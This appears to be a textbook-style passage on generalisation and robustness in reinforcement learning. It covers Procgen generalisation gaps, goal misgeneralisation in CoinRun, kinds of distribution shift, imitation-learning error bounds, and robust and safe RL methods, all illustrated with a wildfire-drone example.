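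LEEP draws several overlapping random subsets of the training contexts and trains one PPO policy on each. Each subset stands in for one environment that is consistent with the evidence. The agent follows a combined policy, which takes the highest probability that any of these policies assigns to each action and rescales the results to add up to 1. If one policy assigns 90% to "left" and 10% to "right", and another assigns 20% and 80%, the maxima are 90% and 80%, which become 53% and 47% after rescaling. The combined policy is therefore close to random where the policies disagree and decisive where they agree. During training, LEEP also penalizes each policy for differing from the combined one, which discourages behavior that suits only that policy's subset.

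The researchers tested LEEP on Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in which a program generates the levels. Each level is a context with its own layout and appearance. They trained LEEP's four linked policies on 200 levels per game, with the same total experience as a single PPO agent, and tested on the full range of levels. Over five training seeds, LEEP scored higher than PPO on Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about the same on BigFish. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training and ended below that of its random starting policy, while LEEP avoided this decline.

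Further tests on Maze and Heist suggest that the links between ensemble members matter. An ensemble without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP. Averaging the members' probabilities also worked less well than taking the highest one.

These results cover four games, chosen because earlier work had found large generalisation gaps in them. Four policies are also a crude sample of the possible environments, but limited computer memory ruled out using more. LEEP's combined policy has no memory of earlier attempts, so it can try something different when uncertain but cannot systematically rule out what has failed. The four policies were all trained on subsets of the same levels, so they may share a mistake that every level encourages.

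### What a generalisation gap measures

A small gap between an agent's scores on training levels and new levels can mean that it does well on both or badly on both. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) proposes also comparing scores with those of an agent that acts at random on the same levels. Keshari trained PPO on 200 levels of each of eight Procgen games and tested it on 100 new levels, both by choosing actions randomly according to PPO's probabilities and by always taking the most probable action. Four of the games show how much this choice can affect scores on new levels.

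| Game | Random play | PPO, actions chosen by probability | PPO, most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

In Miner, the same network scored five times as much as random play when it sampled actions by probability, but about half as much as random play when it always took the most probable action. Keshari suggests that the second rule can trap the agent in a failing routine that random play would eventually escape. This would match the repeated guesses in the clothing experiment, but the tests do not isolate the cause. Sampling is not always better, since it lowered the score in Fruitbot. Engineers should at least test a policy with the same rule for choosing actions that it will use in the field. Keshari found 11 published Procgen codebases that test on new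 levels. All of them sampled actions for PPO-style agents, but nine did so without an explicit setting.

On Heist, training scores were a poor guide to performance on new levels. In longer runs, PPO scored 6.94 on training levels, well above the 3.54 for random play. On new levels it scored 3.00, about the same as random play at 3.15. LEEP's gain over PPO on Heist may therefore be a gain over a baseline close to chance.

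Keshari worked alone with limited computing power, and most of the agents were weaker than fully trained Procgen agents. But Keshari notes that Heist scores on new levels ended near 2 in the benchmark's original results, which used standard training, so weak training is probably not the whole explanation.

### More levels, or better use of the same ones

*How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2025) compares the effect of adding training contexts with the effect of adding networks. In its simulation, a robot arm reaches for a target, and each context places the arm's shoulder at a different angle around the target. Training used a few evenly spaced angles, while the tests could use any angle. New networks learned to copy a policy that already performed well at the training angles, a technique called distillation.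 A single network scored 0.39 on the test after training at two angles, 0.78 after four and 1.11 after eight. Its training score was about 1.17 each time, so the training score did not reflect the differences in test performance.

Averaging 100 networks trained at four angles raised the test score from 0.78 to 0.98, but one network trained at eight angles did better still. The study offers an explanation by proving, under strict assumptions, an upper bound on the lost return. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of networks. The other part depends on how well the training contexts cover the possible ones, and adding networks does not reduce it.

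More varied experience within the same contexts can help too. In a second task, where an agent navigated four connected rooms, Weltevrede and colleagues collected extra data by starting the trained policy from unusual positions. Ten networks distilled from these data did significantly better in new layouts than the original agent. Collecting the data required about 12% more simulated experience. For the drone, this would mean starting some missions from unusual positions over the same 200 fires.

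A thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), found that agents generalised better as the number of training tasks grew. An ordinary agent did as well as a planning agent only when every training episode used a new task. This is easy in a simulator that can generate endless tasks, but rarely possible outside one. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) tries to compensate for having few training contexts by estimating what experience in slightly different ones would have looked like. The estimates are linear approximations around a training context, so they are likely to be accurate only for contexts close to it.

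Engineers can also discourage memorisation directly. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) added a complexity penalty to PPO policies trained on 500 hard levels of four Procgen games. Final scores on new levels rose in three of the games, and the agent learned faster in the fourth. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead adjusted the reward to improve scores on separate validation levels, which also helped in unseen environments. Engineers who use validation levels this way need a third set of levels for an unbiased test.

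### Pursuing the wrong goal competently

The agents described so far failed because they had not learned how to earn the reward in a new situation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studied a different failure, *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent acts competently in a new situation but pursues something that merely coincided with its intended goal in training.

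Their main experiment used CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The researchers trained PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin against a wall at the right-hand end. They then tested the agent with the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the hazards and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

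The CoinRun agent trained with the correct reward on a large sample of 100,000 levels. In all of them, going right also led to the coin, so an agent could earn full reward by pursuing either goal. This differs from giving the agent the wrong reward, such as rewarding an ambulance service for fast response when the aim is survival. An agent trained on the wrong reward can score well and still do harm, whereas the CoinRun agent scored badly in testing on the same reward it was trained with.

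The agent might have learned to head for the wall rather than simply to go right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time. Yet the critic, the part of PPO that predicts returns, predicted the highest returns just before the wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference. The same training had taught the policy to move right and the critic to value reaching the wall, so the two networks had learned different substitutes for the goal.

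The same thing happened in other games. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour and not the shape. In a third game, the agent was rewarded for opening chests with keys. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting all of them made sense. When keys were plentiful, the agent still went out of its way to collect more than it could use.

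A drone could make the same kind of mistake. If the fastest-moving edge of every simulated fire is downwind, flying downwind earns the same return as finding the fastest edge. When a real fire spreads fastest uphill, against a light breeze, the drone might still fly smoothly and keep clear of the flames, but send the crew clear pictures of the slower downwind edge.

### Testing skills and goals separately

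A success rate alone may not reveal that an agent has learned the wrong goal. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude program that kept moving right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%. The researchers think the agent's small advantage came from avoiding hazards, because they saw it jump endlessly against the right-hand wall while the coin was in view behind the agent.

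An agent that loses competence usually fails visibly, by crashing, getting stuck or running out of time. Testing on more levels from the same generator, especially difficult ones, can reveal this. It cannot reveal goal misgeneralisation if the intended goal and its substitute coincide in every level. A CoinRun agent that has learned to go right rather than to reach the coin could pass a million new levels with the coin at the right-hand end. Testers have to guess what the agent might be pursuing instead, build situations where that goal leads somewhere else, and record where the agent goes as well as its score. For the drone, that means simulating fires that spread fastest upwind. Monitoring for crashes or erratic flight would probably miss the problem, because the drone would be flying well.

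Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test of whether pursuing some goal explains an agent's path better than following a rule without a goal. If the goal explanation fits better but the reward is low, the agent has misgeneralised its goal. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability above 99.9% that an agent heading for the wrong place was pursuing a goal, and about 7% for an agent that had lost its way. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

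The definition also leaves open how low a reward must be to count as "low". In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) suggest a useful reference point for harm, namely what would have happened without the agent. A drone that films the wrong flank is worse than no drone if the crew would otherwise have sent a lookout.

### Training on the cases that separate the goals

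A small amount of the right variety in training can help a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent pursued it much more often in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In Langosco and colleagues' maze, by contrast, the agent kept favouring the corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area in training.

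*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why an agent may not learn the intended goal when only a few training levels distinguish it from a substitute. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and 1% of training levels distinguish the two goals. A policy that always pursues the substitute then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible return might produce either that policy or one that pursues the intended goal.

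In three grid worlds, the researchers trained agents with domain randomisation, which draws levels at random from a fixed range, and varied the share of separating levels. The agents pursued the wrong goal until that share reached about 10% in two of the games and 1% in the third, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule.

An alternative training method uses *regret*, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent actually gets. An agent that pursues the wrong goal has high regret on levels where the right goal requires different behavior. A second program looks for high-regret levels and trains the agent on them more often. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum provably comes within ε of the best possible return on any mix of levels from the same set. The most advanced version of the method avoided the wrong goal in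 all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished it from the right one.

That version used the best possible return on every level, which a separate algorithm had found by solving each one. Without this information, the program had to estimate regret from the best return the agent had achieved so far. In the keys-and-chests game, the estimates were so poor that the same method did worse than domain randomisation. An engineer with a wildfire simulator would probably have to rely on estimates too, since nobody can compute the best possible flight over every fire.

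Armstrong and colleagues instead had the agent learn about the new levels without receiving any reward there. Their method, ACE, recorded pictures from 50 levels with randomly placed coins and produced two guesses about the goal. A person chose the right one by comparing two pictures. After further training on that guess, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of new levels. A version that pursued both guesses without asking anyone got it in 65.42%. ACE is proprietary to the researchers' company, Aligned AI, so the results are hard for others to check. ACE also changes the policy after exploring the new conditions, so the results do not show that a frozen policy would cope with them.

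Regret-based training works before deployment, but it needs levels where the goals call for different behavior, and a reward that is correct on those levels. When the initial set had no such levels, training succeeded only if the program could create them by editing existing ones. In a simulator where the fastest edge of a fire is always downwind, someone would first have to change how the simulated fires spread.

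## Which parts of the environment can change, and how to measure the effect

A drone that handles new simulated fires well may still fail over a real one, because deployment can change the process that generates its experience. Soot may cover the lens, or the wind may be stronger than any in the simulator. A policy that copes with one of these changes may not cope with the other, so engineers need a list of what can change. Wibowo and colleagues build one from a single step of interaction. The probability that a state s, observation o, action a, next state s′ and reward r occur together is a product:

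p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) × p(o | s) × p(a | s, o) × p(s′ | s, a) × p(r | s, a, s′)

Each factor comes from a different part of the process. After the first step, earlier steps determine s, so p(s) counts as a separate part only at the start of an episode. That leaves five things that can change.

| Component | Example for the wildfire drone |
|---|---|
| Initial state | The crew launches from a ridge, but every training flight began in a valley. |
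| Observation mechanism | Soot on the lens darkens the image of the same fire. |
| Policy implementation | Engineers round the network's numbers to fit a small processor, and it sometimes picks a different bank angle for the same image. |
| Transition dynamics | A worn motor gives less thrust, so the same command leads to a different position. |
| Reward mechanism | Commanders now care more about one village road than about the length of front mapped. |

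A worn motor does not count as a change in policy implementation, because the network still outputs the same command and the motor responds to it differently.

In some cases, which part of the environment has changed depends on what the model includes in the state. The drone's state includes the wind, so launching into a stronger wind than any in training is a change in the initial state. If the wind starts to gust in ways that the simulator never produced, the transition dynamics have changed. Similarly, Wibowo and colleagues treat weather that stays fixed for a whole simulated drive as part of the initial state. They treat a moved camera as a change in the observation mechanism.

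The environment can change between training and use, as when a drone trained on grass fires flies over timber, or during use, as when soot builds up in flight. Both can happen on the same mission. Wibowo and colleagues call the first case out-of-distribution generalisation and the second non-stationarity, and treat the same five components as able to change in either case.

### When the data change but the environment does not

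If the drone's flight logs suddenly contain many more images of the upwind side of fires, the wind patterns may have changed, or engineers may have installed a retrained policy that flies upwind more often. In the second case, every component works as before and the agent has gone to different places. Wibowo and colleagues count a difference as a distribution shift only if at least one component has changed, and learning new weights does not count as such a change.

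The same rule covers two other common mismatches. A policy trained on old flight records may choose manoeuvres that rarely appear in them, which is a gap in the data. A learned model of the fire may predict its spread badly because it was inaccurate from the start. Neither mismatch shows that the environment has changed.

Data can also look the same after a shift. Suppose the fire is to the drone's left at launch in 70% of training flights but only 30% of real ones, and a new camera mirrors the image. The drone still sees fire on the left at 70% of launches. Both the fire's usual position and the camera have changed, but neither change can be detected from the images until the drone turns and the picture moves the wrong way.

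### Five changes to one small world

To compare the components, Wibowo and colleagues trained DQN, PPO and A2C agents in a grid of 30 by 30 cells with ten obstacles and one target. A2C (advantage actor-critic) is similar to PPO but does not limit policy changes. Each agent could observe only the cells around it. After 250 episodes, the researchers changed one component, and the agents continued learning for another 150. Each combination was run five times.

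The changes were simple. The agent started from the right side of the grid instead of the bottom, or the obstacles began to move one cell per step. The field of view shifted by one cell in both directions. The software rounded the network's outputs before choosing an action. The last change raised the penalty for each movement from 0.0001 to 0.1, and cut both the penalty for hitting an obstacle and the reward for reaching the target from 10 to 1.

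The *shift adaptation score* (SAS) summarises how well each agent coped:

SAS = √(Z_final × Z_end) / (1 + (T_rec / H) × (1 − Δ_rec) × (1 − Z_end))

Z is the success rate, from 0 to 1, and Z_end is its value at the end of the H episodes after the shift. Z_final is the average over those episodes, moved up to halfway back towards the average before the shift. T_rec is the time from the shift until the agent, after its low point, reaches the target of 90% success, or H if it never does. Δ_rec is the rise in Z from the low point to the end. Better performance therefore increases the numerator, while slower recovery increases the denominator and lowers the score, especially when the agent is still doing badly at the end.

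| Component changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Observation mechanism | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Policy implementation | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |
| Transition dynamics | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
| Reward mechanism | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |

The ranking depends on what changed. DQN was far ahead when obstacles began to move, but last when the starting point or the field of view changed. An engineer who tested only moving obstacles would choose DQN, even though PPO did best when the field of view changed. Many of the smaller differences may be due to chance, since results varied widely between the five runs. Each component changed in only one way and by one amount, so the table cannot show which component matters most in general.

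Disturbances to different components are hard to compare by size. Wibowo and colleagues cite published tests of PPO on a simulated running robot, in which random noise added to the observations cut the return by 84%, while noise with the same standard deviation added to the actions cut it by 34%. The same standard deviation does not make the two disturbances equally severe, because observations and actions have different units and ranges.

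### What a single score hides

A2C scored 0.736 after the change in policy implementation, and PPO scored 0.733 after the change in observations. Averaged over the runs, A2C's success rate never fell below 76% and ended at 78%, while PPO's fell to 54% and ended at 90%. PPO's result might be preferable for a video game, but for a drone the dip could mean several lost aircraft before the recovery.

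The formula can also reverse a sensible ranking. Suppose agent A's success rate drops from 95% to a steady 50%, while agent B's is 50% throughout. B scores 0.50 and A scores 0.38. But if B dips to 49% even once, the formula treats it as having failed a required recovery to 90%, and B's score falls to about 0.33, below A's.

Some of the apparent adaptation may be ordinary learning. Before the shift, DQN succeeded in 96% of episodes and PPO in only 73%, so PPO still had much to learn about the original task. PPO's average success rate rose after observations and policy implementation changed, but it stayed below that of PPO agents in an unchanged environment.

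For a frozen policy, the most relevant measure is the immediate drop in success rate, before any new learning. Wibowo and colleagues report this drop separately from the SAS, but their success rates are averages over the previous 50 episodes. One new episode can move that average by at most two percentage points, so the reported drops of zero to two points barely measure the immediate damage. A test of a frozen policy would need many episodes under the changed conditions with learning switched off.

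### How small errors grow

A shift can do more damage the longer a mission lasts. For example, a gust tips a drone to an angle that it rarely reached in training. The camera now shows mostly sky, the network outputs a poor correction, and the next view is even less familiar. The drone's own actions are then taking it into unfamiliar states, even if the gust has ended.

The best-known analysis of this process concerns imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the guaranteed loss grows with the square of the mission's length:

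J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

In this formula, J is the expected total cost of a mission, π is the learned policy, π* is the expert, and T is the number of steps, each of which has a cost between 0 and 1. ε is the average probability that the learned policy disagrees with the expert in the states the expert visits. The formula contains T² because the policy has T chances to make its first mistake, each with an average probability of at most ε, and that mistake may raise the cost of all the remaining steps, of which there are at most T.

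Suppose the drone gets a penalty of 1 for every step on which it has lost the fire front, and it disagrees with the expert once in 10,000 steps. At ten decisions a second, a one-minute flight has 600 steps, and the bound on the extra penalty is 600² × 0.0001 = 36. A ten-minute flight has ten times as many steps, 6,000, and its bound is a hundred times as large, 3,600.

This is a worst case in which the policy never recovers. Some problems reach quadratic growth, but many drones would find the front again within seconds. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a better bound for such cases, J(π*) + uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 10, the extra cost is at most 0.6 for the one-minute flight and 6 for the ten-minute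 one. If the drone has turned into a valley it cannot climb out of, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic in T again.

The better bound uses ε measured in the states that the learned policy itself visits. To make this error small, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner controls the agent while the expert supplies the correct actions, an arrangement also common in teacher-student training. Each retraining uses all the data collected so far.

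Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that even without further access to the expert, the upper bound on the loss from a given number of demonstrations can grow only linearly with mission length. Their proof assumes that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, that a single network able to represent the expert is used at every step, and that training uses the log loss, which penalises the network for giving the expert's action a low probability. It bounds the chance of any mistake during a whole mission instead of adding up the chances of a mistake at each step. Quadratic growth can return if each time step has its own policy or if the expert acts partly at random.

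With continuous actions, error can grow much faster than quadratically with the number of steps. The original bound is useless here because ε counts every mismatch as a mistake, and a copied bank angle will almost never match the expert's exactly, so ε is close to 1. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed systems in which disturbances die out on their own, yet the error of any smooth, deterministic policy learned only from demonstrations grows exponentially with the number of steps. The demonstrations fit two possible systems, and a policy that copies the expert well enough for one destabilises the other. These systems were designed to be hard. In Foster and colleagues' experiments, a simulated walking robot also had continuous actions, but its loss, relative to the total reward available, did not grow with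 the length of the task.

More varied demonstrations can prevent the exponential growth, and so can *action chunking*, in which the policy selects several actions at once and executes them all before using a new observation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both.

None of these bounds applies directly to an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Such an agent trains in the states its own actions lead to, so under nominal conditions it has already encountered the results of its mistakes. A shift takes it to states it never encountered in training, where it lacks this protection, and no simple formula gives the resulting drop in performance.

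### Faults that begin in the middle of a task

Many robot tests change the scene before the robot starts. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer, has 22 changes that are in place from the start and 20 that begin while the arm is moving, including moved objects, blocked cameras, repeated commands and dropped items. The researchers tested 17 large pretrained policies without further training. These policies take camera images and a written instruction as input.

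Without any change, the policies succeeded in 64% to 98% of attempts. Changes present from the start lowered success by about 32 percentage points on average, and mid-task faults lowered it by 26.5 points. The smaller drop does not mean that mid-task faults are milder, because the two sets differ and many of the mid-task faults are brief.

The effect of a change at one point in a task is a poor guide to the effect of a similar change at another. The policy LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of attempts when the container that should receive an object was in a new position from the start, but in only 29.2% when the container moved after the arm had picked up the object. With camera changes, it succeeded less often when the change was present from the start (6.3%) than when it happened mid-task (60.8%).

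Observing more often did not reliably help a robot arm handle mid-task faults in a test of five policies and five kinds of fault. Action chunking could make these faults harder to handle, because the arm takes no new observation until it has finished a chunk of planned actions. The test varied how much of each chunk the policies carried out before observing again. Average success was 21.6% with whole chunks, 24.1% with half chunks and 19.2% with an eighth. Perhaps more frequent observation did not help because a policy trained without faults has not learned how to respond to them.

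Averages again hid complete failures. MolmoAct2 had the best average under changes present from the start, at 71.2%, but never succeeded when the timing of its commands was changed, such as by a fixed delay. Fifteen of the 17 policies succeeded in at most 5% of attempts under that change.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also tested changes in combination. Five policies succeeded in 70% to 88% of attempts when the opening for the object was tighter, and in 87% to 99% when the object was a different colour. With both changes, they succeeded in only 9% to 13%. If the two changes had caused failures independently, even the weakest policy would have succeeded in more than 60% of attempts.

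The results of the combined tests need caution because all five policies had success rates near 12.5%, or one task in eight, so the combination may have made seven of the eight tasks close to impossible for any policy. In another test, with an obstruction at the object's target location, the same five policies had success rates of 15% to 21%. Adding a sudden displacement of the arm raised these to between 60% and 81%. A second fault should not make a task so much easier, so the obstruction probably worked differently in the two tests. The benchmark also leaves out changes in mass and friction, which matter for a worn motor or a heavier payload.

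Studies of robustness and adaptation often leave out some kinds of change. Wibowo and colleagues classified the changes tested in 11 such studies, chosen as illustrations, and found none that changed the observation mechanism or the policy implementation. Those studies would not show how well an agent performs with soot on a lens or with its network compressed for a small processor.

A claim that the drone is "robust to wind" is therefore too vague to rely on. Readers need to know which component changed, by how much, when the change began and what else changed with it. An adequate claim might be that a frozen policy trained in winds of up to 8 metres per second keeps its estimate of the fire front within 200 metres of the true position on 95% of missions in winds of up to 12 metres per second. The claim would also specify that this holds whether the wind rises before launch or in flight,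 and with soot on up to a tenth of the lens at the same time. The success rate at 8 metres per second with a clean lens should appear beside it, so that readers can see how much the changes reduce the success rate. The claim would still not cover other changes, such as a worn motor.

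## Training methods meant to withstand change, and how well they work

Ordinary training maximises the average return under nominal conditions, so the drone has no reason to prepare for winds that its simulator never produces. Robust reinforcement learning trains for a range of possible environments instead. Its classic model, the robust Markov decision process, replaces the single transition function T with a set of candidates and looks for the policy with the best worst case:

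max over π of [ min over T in the set of J(π, T) ]

Here J(π, T) is the expected return of policy π in an environment that follows T.

### The price of preparing for the worst

Suppose policy A scores 100 in calm weather and 20 in a storm, while policy B scores 80 and 60. If a fraction p of missions encounter a storm, A averages 100 − 80p and B averages 80 − 20p, so B is better on average only if more than a third of missions encounter one. Under the worst-case rule, B is the better policy however rare storms are, because its lowest score is 60 and A's is 20. If one mission in 20 encounters a storm, A averages 96 and B averages 79, so following the rule lowers the average score by 17 points. That loss may be acceptable if a score of 20 means a lost aircraft.

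Moos, Hansel and colleagues (2022) explain in *Robust Reinforcement Learning* that worst-case solutions are conservative because they ignore how likely each case is. One alternative is to maximise the average over a known distribution. Another is distributionally robust optimisation, which treats the distribution as uncertain and maximises the average under the worst plausible one. Suppose policy A scores 100 on calm missions and 20 on stormy ones, while policy B scores 80 and 60. If weather records put the share of stormy missions between 10% and 25%, the worst plausible share is 25%. A then averages 80 and B averages 75, so A is the better choice under this method. If the share could be as high as 40%, the averages are 68 and 72, and B is better.

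All of these choices depend on which conditions the set includes. If it includes a hurricane in which every flying policy scores 0, the worst-case rule selects a drone that stays on the ground and scores 5 in all weather. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) points out that earlier methods assumed someone had already chosen a sensible set.

Exact methods usually also assume that the worst T can differ for every state and action. This keeps the calculation manageable, because the minimum then fits inside the Bellman equation:

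Q(s, a) = r + γ × min over T of E[ max Q(s′, a′) ]

It also makes the plan more pessimistic. The drone may plan for a headwind on the way out and on the way back, although no steady wind could produce both.

### Randomising the simulator

Domain randomisation is the simplest method in common use. At the start of each training episode, the simulator draws new values for physical properties such as mass, friction and motor strength. Training maximises the policy's average return over all these values, so the policy would choose A unless storms made up more than a third of training. The method works with almost any algorithm and takes little compute with parallel simulators. The controller of the Loon stratospheric balloons, for example, trained in randomised winds.

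Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested whether randomising over a wider range of values is safer in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, using 18 simulated control tasks. They trained PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 (which plans with a learned model of the environment) without randomisation and with four ranges of different widths. The narrowest range varied body mass by 15% in either direction, and the widest ran from half the normal mass to 1.8 times it. They also varied damping, friction, motor strength and limb length.

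One set of tests used 15 environments with masses 15% to 30% away from normal and similar changes to the other properties. The two widest training ranges covered all of these conditions and the narrowest covered none. Yet the wide ranges did not consistently do better, and the narrowest did well on one task, spinning an object with a robot finger. The researchers suggest that a wide range makes the task harder to learn and leaves less practice in each part of the range. But they tested only the best training seed for each setting, so some of the differences may come from lucky runs.

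Domain randomisation varies only the properties its designers thought to include. If they vary only motor strength, the policy gets no practice with a camera that lags by a tenth of a second.

### Training against an opponent

Random draws rarely produce the most harmful gust at the moment when the drone is most vulnerable. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced RARL, which trains a second network to find such cases. This adversary applies forces of limited size to the robot, standing in for the simulator's errors. Its reward is the negative of the agent's, so it learns to apply those forces where they do the most damage. For the drone, that might be during a steep turn beside a ridge.

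*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies RARL to small aircraft much like the wildfire drone. PPO first improves the agent while the adversary's weights stay fixed, then the adversary improves against the fixed agent, and the cycle repeats. The argument for using an adversary is that training against random disturbances often takes a lot of data to produce a robust policy.

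Ideally, training ends when neither the agent nor its adversary can improve against the other. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) notes that this point can be prohibitively hard to find with deep networks. According to the review of earlier work in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), RARL can be unstable even in linear systems with quadratic costs, which are among the simplest control problems.

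Adversarial training can fail when the adversary learns faster than the agent. For example, a drone that crashes whatever it does learns little about which actions are better. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) addresses this by scoring the adversary on the ratio of the harm it does to the square of the force it uses. If doubling the force only doubles the harm, the ratio halves, so the adversary scores better by timing its pushes well than by pushing harder.

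Alternating Training with Learned Adversaries (ATLA) also trains the agent against an adversary, but this adversary alters the agent's sensor readings, within a small limit, rather than the physics. The agent maximises its return despite the misleading readings. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a stronger version, ATLA-SA, in *RobustRLlib*, their library and benchmark of robust methods. ATLA-SA adds a penalty when a small change in the observation would greatly change the policy's choice of action, and it gives the policy a memory of the last 100 steps.

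Adversarial training protects an agent only against changes within the limits set on the adversary. In a driving game with camera images, Chen and colleagues let the ATLA adversary change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, whereas smoke can replace the whole picture. Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation, and Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in their survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that even networks with the latest defences may fail under more sophisticated attacks.

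### Keeping within a safety budget

The methods above protect the return, which may not include everything that matters. Safe reinforcement learning measures harm separately, as a cost c at each step, and aims to maximise the expected return while keeping the expected total cost within a budget d. For the drone, the cost might count seconds spent directly over flames. Robust safe methods try to keep the policy within this budget when the real environment differs from the simulator.

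Domain randomisation does not ensure that a policy stays within its safety budget in reality, even if every simulator is close to reality. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves this with an example that has three states and two actions. In a numerical version, a drone chooses between two routes to a spot with a good view above flames. Reaching the spot earns reward and incurs cost. The first route gets there 55% of the time in every simulator and the second 50% of the time, but the real figures are 60% and 55%. If the budget allows the drone to reach the spot at most 55% of the time, training picks the first route, which earns more and meets the budget in simulation but exceeds it in reality. Giving some simulators more weight than others would not help, because they all have the same error.

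SPiDR, the method that As and colleagues propose, makes uncertain manoeuvres count as costly. At each step of training, it runs the same state and action through several simulators with different physical properties and measures how far their predictions differ. It then replaces the cost with

c + λv

where v is the variance of the predicted next states, added up over the parts of the state, and λ sets how much disagreement counts. Apart from this penalty, training works as in domain randomisation.

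As and colleagues prove that a policy's real cost is at most its simulated cost plus a term for the mismatch between the simulators and reality. A policy that meets the budget with a large enough penalty is therefore also safe in reality, as measured by expected cost. But nobody can calculate the mismatch without data from the real system, so SPiDR substitutes disagreement among the simulators, and engineers have to choose λ. The proof that this substitute is adequate assumes that reality is close to the mix of simulators. Simulators that all left out the effect of wind on the aircraft, as the 2018 wildfire simulations did, could agree closely and still be wrong.

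The researchers tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car, with five trials per policy, and on a four-legged robot, with ten. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both real machines. SPiDR stayed within it on both. SPiDR also achieved a higher return on the car, because the other policies often overshot the target, and a similar return on the robot. Five or ten trials cannot rule out occasional failures, but they were enough to expose a problem that did not appear in simulation.

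Queeney and Benosman (2023) take another approach in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, RAMU, needs only one training environment, which could be the real one. For each recorded step from state s to state s′, it invents five alternative outcomes:

s + (s′ − s)(1 + x)

In the RAMU experiments, x is a random number between −0.2 and 0.2, drawn separately for each part of the state, so every observed change becomes up to 20% larger or smaller. The critic then estimates the future cost of each of five outcomes. An ordinary average would weight each estimate at 20%, but RAMU gives the worst one about 46% and the best about 6%. If the estimates are 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, the ordinary average is 6 and RAMU's is about 7.9. RAMU treats rewards in the same pessimistic way.

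RAMU can only invent outcomes by stretching or shrinking movements that occurred in the data. If the drone did not drift sideways during a step, none of the five alternatives includes sideways drift, so RAMU cannot add a crosswind that the training data lacked.

Queeney and Benosman compared RAMU with other methods on five simulated tasks. They used five training seeds and tested the policies in environments with altered physics. The table shows how often the policies met the safety budget, and their average return and safety cost relative to ordinary safe reinforcement learning.

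| Training method | Within budget | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe reinforcement learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation, wrong property varied | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Domain randomisation, right property varied | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Adversary controlling 5% of actions | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

Domain randomisation helped only when the researchers varied the property that would change in the tests. The robust methods also earned higher average returns than ordinary training, but those averages cover only altered environments, where the ordinary policy performed poorly. They do not rule out the possibility that robust training lowers returns under nominal conditions.

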